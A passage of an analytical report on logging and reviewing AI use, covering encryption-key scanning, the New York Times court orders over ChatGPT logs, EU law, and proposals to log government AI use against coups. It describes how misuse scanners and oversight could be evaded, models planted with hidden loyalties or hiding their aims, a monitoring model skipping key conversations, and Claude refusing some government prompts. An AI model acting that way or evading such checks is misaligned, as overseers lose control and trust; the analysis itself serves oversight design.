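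Holding the encryption key gives a customer one useful way to check how Anthropic uses it. The customer creates the key in its own account with a cloud company and gives Anthropic permission to use it. The cloud company then records what Anthropic does with the key, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. Anthropic doesn't write that record, so the customer could use it to look for decryption at unexpected times.

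The customer can also use the same key to stop the scans. Anthropic tells customers that they can remove its access, and a scanner can't search records it can't decrypt. A customer who controls the storage might also be able to delete files before the next scan. In Sharma's bank, an insider who wanted to hide something would need enough authority over the cloud account to do either, which a chief executive or a senior engineer might have.

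The provider could detect a crude attempt of this kind by comparing the number of requests it served with the number of records the scanner could open. It could then suspend a customer whose records were missing. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August one mentions such a check. Without it, a customer could formally comply with the scheme while leaving the scanner with an incomplete log.

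The provider could also leave certain uses out of the logs or exempt a favoured customer from scanning, because it runs the service that produces the records and supplies the software that scans them. The customer might notice missing records if it compared the provider's logs with its own. Each company can therefore partly check the other, but if both wanted to hide the same use, nobody else would have a copy of the log.

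### Results that neither company has published

Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements contain no evidence that either company's system detects more misuse than the safeguards it adds to. The announcements give no figures for the share of misuse detected, the share of alerts that are correct or the time between a theft and an alert. OpenAI's developer guide has none either, although it refers customers to a white paper for more technical detail. The financial firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe tried EFS before the public beta, but the press reports of their tests contain no results.

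If customers report back on every Safety Case, Anthropic should soon be able to estimate the scanner's precision from the share of cases they confirm as misuse. The estimate may be too low, because a company that has lost a key or has a dishonest employee may prefer to call the case a false alarm. Anthropic could not estimate recall from these reports, since customers don't receive alerts about misuse that the scanner missed.

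Customers could test recall themselves with planted cases. A bank could have its own security staff imitate someone using a stolen key for a week and see whether a Safety Case arrived. Many banks could run such tests and compare the results without showing anyone their real conversations.

The number of false alarms will determine how much work customers have taken on. At a bank with a million conversations a day, a scanner that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, as the two classifiers in the earlier worked example did, would produce ten false alarms a day, which staff could read in under two hours. If it flagged 0.05 per cent, as Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests did on live traffic, staff would have 500 flags a day and more than 80 hours of reading. Safety Cases probably combine related conversations, which would reduce the work considerably. Still, a company without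 a large security team may struggle to do what Anthropic's reviewers would have done for it.

The period each scan covers is also unknown. In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic described a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length, and that the company had never argued that 30 days was the right figure. The beta requires customers to keep 30 days of records, but each scan may compare only some of them. An attacker who knew the window's length could spread the work over a longer period.

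Anthropic also says it won't use EFS customers' data to train models or classifiers, which gives up one way to improve its detection. It can still learn from misuse by consumers and by businesses on standard terms, as it did from the 832 banned accounts, but not from conversations that only an EFS customer can see.

### When the customer is the culprit

Both systems send the details of an alert to the customer, which makes sense when the customer is the victim and also works when the culprit is an employee acting alone. If someone in a bank's IT department uses Claude to break into a competitor's network, the bank's security team can question the person, search their computer and take away their access, none of which Anthropic could do.

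If the firm itself is misusing the model, as a spyware company might to build tools for breaking into phones, its own security team would receive the Safety Case and learn which conversations were flagged. The company could tell Anthropic that the work was an authorised test, then split the next job into smaller pieces. Anthropic would have an alert and the company's explanation, but no text to check the explanation against. Under the original 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could have opened the flagged conversations.

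Anthropic would still have some options. Its usage policy and real-time classifiers apply to EFS customers, and repeated alerts about the same firm would be suspicious whatever explanation the firm gave. Anthropic can also refuse to admit a firm, so much depends on how carefully it decides who is eligible. Its September report on misuse listed spyware vendors among the actors it had found, and such a vendor may look like a legitimate security company when it applies.

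OpenAI's Safety Retention addresses this problem more directly, because it lets people at OpenAI read the flagged content. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer who was misusing the model could stop, or move to another provider or an open-weight model, before OpenAI had stored any conversations. OpenAI also couldn't recover earlier conversations it had discarded. And because it would keep only flagged content, its reviewers might never see the harmless-looking requests that made up the rest of a harmful plan.

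A customer who is misusing a model could learn of a review too early even when the provider holds the log. Anthropic's access records are meant to reassure honest customers, but a dishonest one could use them to learn that the safety team had opened a particular message. Police can usually examine a suspect's records without telling the suspect immediately. A reviewer of usage logs would sometimes need to do the same, and customers would then need someone other than the reviewer to confirm later that the secrecy had been justified.

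None of the companies in these arrangements is a third party. The customer is the user whose activity is under review. Anthropic and OpenAI, the providers, earn money from the customers they would have to confront. Amazon and Google run the scan for some EFS customers, which shows that a company other than the developer can operate it, but they also sell access to Claude.

A bank's regulator is the most likely independent reader of its usage log. Bank examiners already inspect confidential records, so they might be able to request the log without becoming the extra data vendor that the banks objected to. They would have to ask within 30 days, unless the bank had kept the records longer, and they would need a way to decrypt and read them. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's other customers have no comparable outside examiner.

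## The court orders over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news organisations and book authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York handles them together. The news organisations wanted to search users' conversations for copied text. The court eventually ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, most of them from people with no connection to the lawsuit.

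The reviewers, who were the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, answered to neither OpenAI nor its users. OpenAI couldn't refuse them access, though it could have refused METR. But they wanted to win a lawsuit, and they were looking for copied text, which is much narrower than looking for misuse in general.

### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the news organisations complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might be evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them, and by May it still hadn't said that it would. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) therefore directed OpenAI to keep and store separately all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a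 privacy law might require it.

OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. It also argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang's second *Order* (2025), of 16 May, repeats a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such people delete more than others, the copying will be underrepresented in the surviving log.

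Wang left the order in force but treated whether the deleted chats were different as an open question, and encouraged both sides to propose a way to find out. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

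The judges' reasoning applies even more strongly to serious misuse, because someone planning a crime has more reason to delete a chat than someone using ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free. If a provider removes chats from its log when users delete them, the people under review can remove evidence from it.

The order to preserve "all output log data" applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans, or to API customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI did not store. OpenAI kept the saved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

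The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts associated with roughly 90 website domains that the news organisations had named. Most of these look like news sites, so the plaintiffs presumably suspected these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles. A provider looking for misuse could similarly keep most users' logs for a short time and keep logs longer for accounts it has a specific reason to suspect, but it would lose the early conversations of anyone it came to suspect later.

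### How the plaintiffs got 20 million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a little metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. The company told the court that it couldn't search for every mention of the Times without decompressing billions of chats. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

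They picked the conversations themselves from a list of metadata, which gave them an advantage over METR's reviewers, who received transcripts that OpenAI's staff had selected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. The sample came from conversations that OpenAI ordinarily kept, so it left out those that users had deleted before the preservation order.

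In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the news organisations wanted all of it. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. The next day she extended the order to the book authors. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

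The first dispute was about relevance. In its objections to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the news organisations' own expert expected only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to involve their work. Wang had already ruled on 3 December that the other conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI was relying on fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Fair use depends partly on what the copier does with the material and whether this harms the market for the original. The other conversations would therefore be evidence if OpenAI argued that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

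OpenAI also argued that handing over everything was disproportionate to the need. It proposed finding copied passages with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. It would measure other uses with classifiers, so nobody would have to read those chats. The news organisations objected that this raised problems under the "work product" rule, which protects a lawyer's preparation for a case. OpenAI answered that both sides had used such methods for months without anyone raising the problem.

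OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer private conversations, and the company complained that Wang had never addressed it. The approach would suit a misuse review less well, because a reviewer who has to give the provider search terms reveals what the review is looking for and can miss whatever the terms don't match. OpenAI's own searches for signs of the Hugging Face intrusion had left out most of the relevant activity.

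On privacy, OpenAI relied on a 2010 ruling about wiretapped phone calls, in which an appeal court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of conversations without limiting it to relevant ones. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He also found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order.

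The distinction is real but settles little, because a person who chose to send a message to OpenAI did not choose to send it to a newspaper's lawyers. Stein could also overturn Wang's rulings only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he was not deciding what arrangement would be best.

The users had no part in the argument. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* complains that nobody had asked or notified them. OpenAI argued on their behalf, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from its opponents. OpenAI noted that the Times had successfully resisted handing over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had claimed reporter's privilege, which most ChatGPT users couldn't do, but it also had lawyers in the case to make the claim.

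### What de-identification leaves in

To de-identify the sample, OpenAI unpacked each conversation and removed names, contact information and numeric identifiers, such as account numbers. By late October 2025, it had spent two and a half months on the work.

Its witnesses swore that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone. Medical details, personal finances, source code and trading strategies could stay in the logs. The process therefore protected people mainly by making it hard for reviewers to tell whose secrets they were reading.

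That protection is weaker for free text than for a table. Someone can delete the column of names from a table of patients, but any sentence in a conversation may identify the writer, and several harmless details may do so together. Suppose a user writes that she is the only vet on a small island, that her husband teaches at its school and that she is thinking of leaving him. She gives no name, address or number, but everyone on the island would know who wrote it. Software that looks for names would miss this, and software that tried to remove every unusual detail would remove much of the conversation.

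OpenAI's filing cites a well-known case from 2006, when the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. People often write much more about themselves in chats than in searches.

Redacting too much also causes problems. On 15 January 2026 Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). A program that removes details to protect users might also remove journalists' names and parts of quoted articles, so heavy redaction could hide evidence of copying.

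A misuse reviewer would lose even more from de-identification. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) observes that chat logs don't show the context in which someone uses the answer. A request for an email about an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone whose friend owes them money. The recipient's name and the sender's other chats might help a reviewer tell them apart, but de-identification would remove the name and could break the link to the other chats. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic needed that kind of link to connect 29 accounts to one person.

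The protective order was meant to protect private information that de-identification left in the logs. Such an order restricts who may see the evidence that the parties exchange and what they may do with it, and a court can punish anyone who breaks it. Wang relied on the order already in force in the case and asked the parties to discuss further privacy measures. As OpenAI argued, a protective order can limit how far private text spreads after the other side has it, but the other side still reads it. A Times spokesperson's statement to reporters that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), is therefore too strong.

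Orders of this kind usually allow evidence to be used only in the lawsuit. A lawyer who found a plan for an attack might therefore need the court's permission to tell the police, who would then need OpenAI's help to identify the author. A misuse reviewer would need a clear duty to report certain findings and a way to recover the user's identity.

### Why a sample suited the copyright question

The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, and a large sample gives a good estimate even if it rarely does. If the sample contained 1,200 relevant conversations, the margin of error would be about 70 conversations either way. It wouldn't matter which users had received the copied text, because the claim is against OpenAI.

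A sample of 20 million conversations could easily miss a particular dangerous user. If OpenAI had 20 billion stored conversations, the sample would be 0.1 per cent of them and would probably miss a campaign of 50 conversations. At an illustrative rate of one case of misuse per million conversations, it would include about 20 cases and leave out nearly 20,000. The sample was also old, since its newest conversations dated from November 2024 and OpenAI was still redoing the redactions 14 months later.

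Even with court orders, the plaintiffs had trouble finding out what records existed. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may contain more copying than later conversations. The order, quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), left the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the new logs.

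In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that the company had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the organisations' content. If the second allegation is true, it casts doubt on one of the reasons for using a sample. A court can penalise a company for hiding evidence only after the other side discovers that the evidence exists.

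The wider case was still undecided in early November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

### What EU law would allow

The preservation order lasted four and a half months. A permanent log kept to detect misuse would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, if it included personal data about people in the EU. The two most relevant limits in Article 5 are data minimisation and storage limitation. Data minimisation means a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

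Neither limit sets a fixed number of days. A provider could argue that it needs 30 days of conversations, or even a year, to detect misuse that spans several sessions, but it would have to show why a shorter period wouldn't do. Logging every user is harder to justify than logging only suspects, because nearly all users are innocent. The provider's best argument is that it can't tell in advance whose conversations will matter. A regulator might accept this as a reason to keep full transcripts for a few weeks, and then expect the provider to delete all of them except those from flagged accounts.

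De-identifying a log wouldn't necessarily exempt it from these limits. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but it does apply if someone could reasonably be expected to trace the text back to a person. The island vet's conversation would probably still count as personal data.

Article 17 of the GDPR also lets people ask a company to erase their data. The exceptions include legal claims and legal obligations, but an obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American court order would not qualify as one. On whether the preservation order broke the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order. The October agreement released European chats from the order, which removed much of the problem.

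The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The system's provider (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26) must each keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

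The required log may also contain much less than a usage log. Under Article 12, the system must record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A company with a recruitment tool could perhaps comply by recording the time, the model version, a reference number for each CV and the score it received, without a transcript.

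For a general-purpose chatbot, the two laws don't conflict, because the AI Act's logging duties usually don't apply. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, so a chatbot sold for general use doesn't become high-risk just because a manager pastes a CV into it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. The company might then have six months of logs while the model's provider, under a zero-retention contract, has none.

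A chatbot's provider therefore cannot justify a complete log by citing a duty under Articles 12, 19 or 26. It would need another legal basis, most likely its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it would have to weigh against its users' privacy.

Both laws give public authorities some access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data-protection regulator demand any personal data it needs to check that companies comply with data-protection law. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a competent authority can request a high-risk system's logs from its provider. Article 92 of the same act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, but it doesn't mention customers' conversations.

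Neither law gives researchers, newspapers or charities a general right to read other people's chats. Nicholas suggests companies could run queries for researchers, publish statistics about use or help users donate their own conversations. Donation avoids most of the privacy problem because users agree to it, but someone using a chatbot to plan a fraud is unlikely to donate those conversations.

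## Proposals to log use by governments and company leaders

The New York court got ChatGPT's logs because OpenAI held them and obeyed the court. A review is much harder to enforce when the person suspected of misuse is a head of state, a senior official or the chief executive of an AI company. That person may control what the system logs, who can read the logs and whether the reviewer keeps their job.

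Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has published two works that propose logging AI use by governments or company leaders. They are *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and a shorter article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026).

### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought argued in a 2025 report that a leader who could give this work to obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

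The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, a level the report judged to be far beyond the systems of April 2025. Rising costs, or a government merger of AI projects, could limit such AI to one or two developers. A developer might bar the public and most of its staff from the most dangerous capabilities, while its chief executive demanded unrestricted access without monitoring, on the grounds that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk. A head of state could demand the same by citing national security. Once AI systems do the research, many of the employees who might have noticed something wrong will have gone.

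The report describes several ways to turn this access into power, and they would leave different traces in a usage log:

- **Hacking the military's robots.** If one developer's AI designed most of a country's autonomous weapons, they might share the same flaws. The log would contain attempts to find and exploit those flaws, which can look much like attempts to fix them.
- **Building a private force.** Automated factories could make drones in secret, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. A reviewer might see weapons designs and factory instructions.
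- **Planting a hidden loyalty.** A chief executive could tell AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models might later run military systems. The instruction might appear in the log only once, perhaps years before the coup.
- **Weakening the checks on power.** A president could use AI to plan election campaigns, surveil opponents and find legal loopholes. Many of these conversations would resemble ordinary political work.

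The coup scenarios are invented, and the case for taking them seriously is mostly argument, though evidence supports some parts of it. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act, but according to the report, such deception is still basic and easy to discover. AI companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them.

Governments are also getting early access to AI models. Under a 2026 executive order, the US government asks participating developers for access to certain models up to 30 days before they are first released to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for choosing these models and decides which ones meet it. Still, giving an agency access up to 30 days early is very different from giving one person sole control of the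 best AI.

### What Forethought would log

Forethought's 2025 report recommends, alongside other safeguards, that AI companies log internal use and review it for attempts to plant hidden loyalties or get around security. It also recommends that they "systematically log and then review patterns of activity", with information about each user's role and duties, because some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. Staff who need a model without safety guardrails could get access only through a channel that logs and monitors them, or only with several people's permission.

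The report proposes that several people, assisted by AI, monitor and review early use of hacking capabilities. Some sensitive AI research would go ahead by default, and reviewers would later compare the log with the researcher's official duties. This comparison matters because a safety researcher may legitimately build a model with a hidden loyalty, for instance to test whether auditors can find it.

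The report's recommendation closest to independent review concerns powerful strategic and persuasive abilities that a company keeps to itself. The report recommends that outsiders at least be able to monitor any use of these abilities, and adds, "Logs and transcripts should be saved and shared with multiple trusted actors." Its candidates for such a role include company employees, auditors, officials, and legislators from several parties. It does not settle practical details such as how long to keep the logs and who would store them.

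Forethought also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which a model alerts independent outsiders when someone asks it for help with a coup. This could work without anyone reading the log, but only if the model recognised the request and the leader hadn't switched to a version without the feature.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a company could accumulate power undetected through its internal use of AI. It recommends that each company create an oversight board and a team that enforces its rules through technical monitoring and human review. Selected government agencies would learn about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures, but not who used it or for what. The board would offer little protection against a chief executive who can overrule it.

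Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It replies that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people may resist a leader's attempt to remove safeguards they benefit from. This is plausible, but it favours logging required by law or contract over logging under a company policy that the chief executive can change.

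### An unlawful request, step by step

Forethought's 2026 article proposes comprehensive logs of the US government's AI use, which would count as federal records, and automatic flags to oversight bodies when an AI system behaves suspiciously. These bodies would ideally be congressional committees or something like the court that secretly authorises surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The article also recommends letting national security whistleblowers talk freely to Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, more capacity to audit these uses of AI.

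Under American law, agencies generally need the National Archives' approval to destroy federal records, so the designation would make it illegal to delete the log secretly. The designation might not cover the president and his closest advisers, whose records fall under a separate law.

The federal government currently publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which is much more limited than complete usage logs. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the inventory listed 3,611 uses on 13 April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. Each entry describes what an agency uses AI for in general and does not record what officials typed.

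Suppose a senior defence official asks an AI system to combine purchased phone-location data with intelligence files and list every journalist who has met a certain opposition senator. Suppose also that this is illegal. The table shows how a system like the one Forethought proposes might handle the request. The details are illustrative because Forethought hasn't published a full design.

| Stage | What should happen | How the executive could stop it |
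|---|---|---|
| Choosing a system | The official uses a model that logs every request | Use an unlogged model, or exempt the official's department |
| Recording | The system stores the request, the answer and the official's name | Switch off logging, delete the entry or use a shared account |
| Flagging | A program recognises possible illegal surveillance | Write the program's rules to allow it, or invent a foreign-intelligence purpose |
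| Delivery | The flag reaches a court or committee | Delay it for a secrecy review, or refuse the recipients clearance |
| Reading | The overseers open the conversation and ask for related ones | Withhold or redact the text, or claim executive privilege |
| Judging | The overseers conclude that the request was illegal | Produce a secret legal opinion that it was lawful |
| Enforcing | A court orders a halt, or Congress investigates and cuts funding | Ignore the order, decline to prosecute or pardon the official |

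Forethought's other proposals help with some of these stages. A technician told to switch off the log could inform Congress, and the GAO could compare the number of logged requests with the agency's computing bills. Flags would be harder to delay if they went straight to the overseers, without an official first deciding whether to forward them.

The program would also need to flag suspicious requests, not only suspicious behaviour by the AI. Even if the model refused to make the list, Congress would want to know that the official had asked for it.

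A log can make misuse harder to hide, but it cannot force an executive to obey a court. At the first stage, the official can hide misuse just by using a different computer. By the last stage, the executive has to defy a court or pardon someone in public. It is unclear whether that would deter many leaders. The article says democratic oversight of this kind does not yet exist and is not on track to.

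### What providers can see of classified use

The company that supplies a model could in principle keep a second log in case a government tampers with its own. But the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, showed that a provider may be able to see little of how its model is used.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that the department and other national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rest largely on Anthropic's statements, but the government did not dispute them. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. A monitoring program gave each prompt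 a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called them "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it also had no "kill switch" for models the department had deployed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

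So a record of risk scores existed, but the provider could not access it. Presumably the department or its platform companies could read the scores. An outside reviewer who obtained them would still need the prompts to know what a high score meant.

The dispute began when the department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted its use by defence contractors. In August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

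On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used its models, so it presumably learned of the operation from a person. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government might now exclude other American providers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

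The ruling doesn't settle whether the government could exclude a company for demanding that logs be kept, because a duty to keep logs is not a restriction on use. But a provider that insisted on reading classified logs would risk a similar dispute, and the department could buy from a competitor instead. A law that applied to every vendor would remove that option.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, says that the department can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI runs the safety programs and has staff with security clearance "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses the models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

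The contract language OpenAI quotes is narrower. It permits "all lawful purposes" and prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under a clause added in March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

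None of the quoted clauses gives OpenAI a right to store the department's conversations or show them to anyone else. Other parts of the contract might, but OpenAI bases its claim to verify use on its description of the system, not on the quoted clauses. Its verification would also be independent of the department but not of OpenAI, which earns money from the contract.

In the hypothetical case, OpenAI's programs might detect a request to match journalists with location data. They could not easily determine whether the official had a lawful reason, because applying terms such as "unconstrained" and "intentionally" requires facts from outside the conversation. A worried engineer with a security clearance could tell OpenAI and the department, but might break the law by telling the press.

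### Secrecy, spies and slower work

Officials have objected strongly to company control over military AI. In April, after the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. These arguments apply to a company that can refuse an operation, and are much weaker against a court or committee that reads the log afterwards and cannot block a request.

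Secrecy is a harder problem, because the prompts may reveal targets or sources. Congress's intelligence committees and the FISA court already handle secrets, so reviewers could read the log without publishing it. But if only a few people may read it, the executive branch has fewer people to mislead or pressure.

A complete log would also be valuable to foreign spies, who could learn what American intelligence doesn't know even from unanswered questions. Forethought, in its 2025 report, calls for strong arguments that nobody can compromise the monitoring system, but doesn't supply them. If each agency kept its own log and sent out only flags, one break-in wouldn't expose everything, but the log would stay with the people under review. Keeping extra copies elsewhere would make the log harder to destroy but easier to steal, a conflict that technical protections can reduce but not remove.

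Officials who know that Congress may read their prompts might avoid asking useful questions, such as whether a plan is legal. Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and considers this a serious concern because of foreign competition. No one has measured the effect. Logging should disrupt work less than blocking does. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A program that only recorded those prompts would have let the work continue.

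False alarms could also waste the overseers' time. If officials had 10 million conversations a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the overseers would have 100 false alarms to read each day, which would take about 17 hours. A committee with staff could manage that, but a less accurate program could easily overwhelm it.

A leader could also avoid the log by switching to an open-weight model. In the coups that Forethought describes, this would weaken the leader, whose advantage comes from having better AI than everyone else. The 2025 report also recommends that companies disclose how much computing power each use takes, which could expose a large unlogged project. But matching journalists with phone locations doesn't require the best model, and an ordinary one on a private server might be enough. The log would then miss the kind of abuse that a government could commit today.

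### Who oversees the reviewer

A body that could read every official's conversations with AI would itself have considerable power. Its members would learn about unannounced policies and officials' private doubts, and they could leak selectively or ignore flags about their allies.

Forethought's 2025 report also warns that if powerful AI systems deferred completely to a committee that interpreted their rules, the committee itself could stage a coup. Its general answer is to divide power among several bodies and share information with legislators from all major parties.

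The FISA court, the GAO and members of both parties in Congress could each receive flags from government logs directly. If any of them could start an investigation without the others' consent, a president would have to win over all of them to keep a flag from being investigated. This arrangement would also increase the risk of leaks and partisan investigations.

The reviewers' own searches should go into a log too. The GAO could examine the committees' searches and the committees could examine the GAO's, so there would be no need for an endless chain of overseers. The body that writes the rules for flags should not be the only one that tests whether the program follows them. Otherwise the arrangement would have the weakness that the Federation of American Scientists criticises in the NSA director's role.

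Reviewers will also need AI to read most of the log, as METR's did, and the leader under review may control the company that made the AI. A model with a hidden loyalty to that leader could skip the conversations that mattered. The 2025 report points out that models from different developers could monitor each other in important settings, but that this would not be possible if a government had merged all the leading developers into one project.

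## Making a log that insiders cannot quietly change

A reviewer can judge only what is in the log, so an insider who can change the log can also influence the review. Investigators faced this problem in 2011 after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. Public logs of certificates now use methods that make such changes visible, and AI providers could borrow most of them, but not the method for catching use that nobody logged.

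### The gaps in DigiNotar's logs

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. When someone visits google.com, the site presents a certificate, and the browser accepts it if a trusted authority has signed it. An attacker who has a false certificate for google.com and can intercept a person's traffic can pose as Google and read what that person sends.

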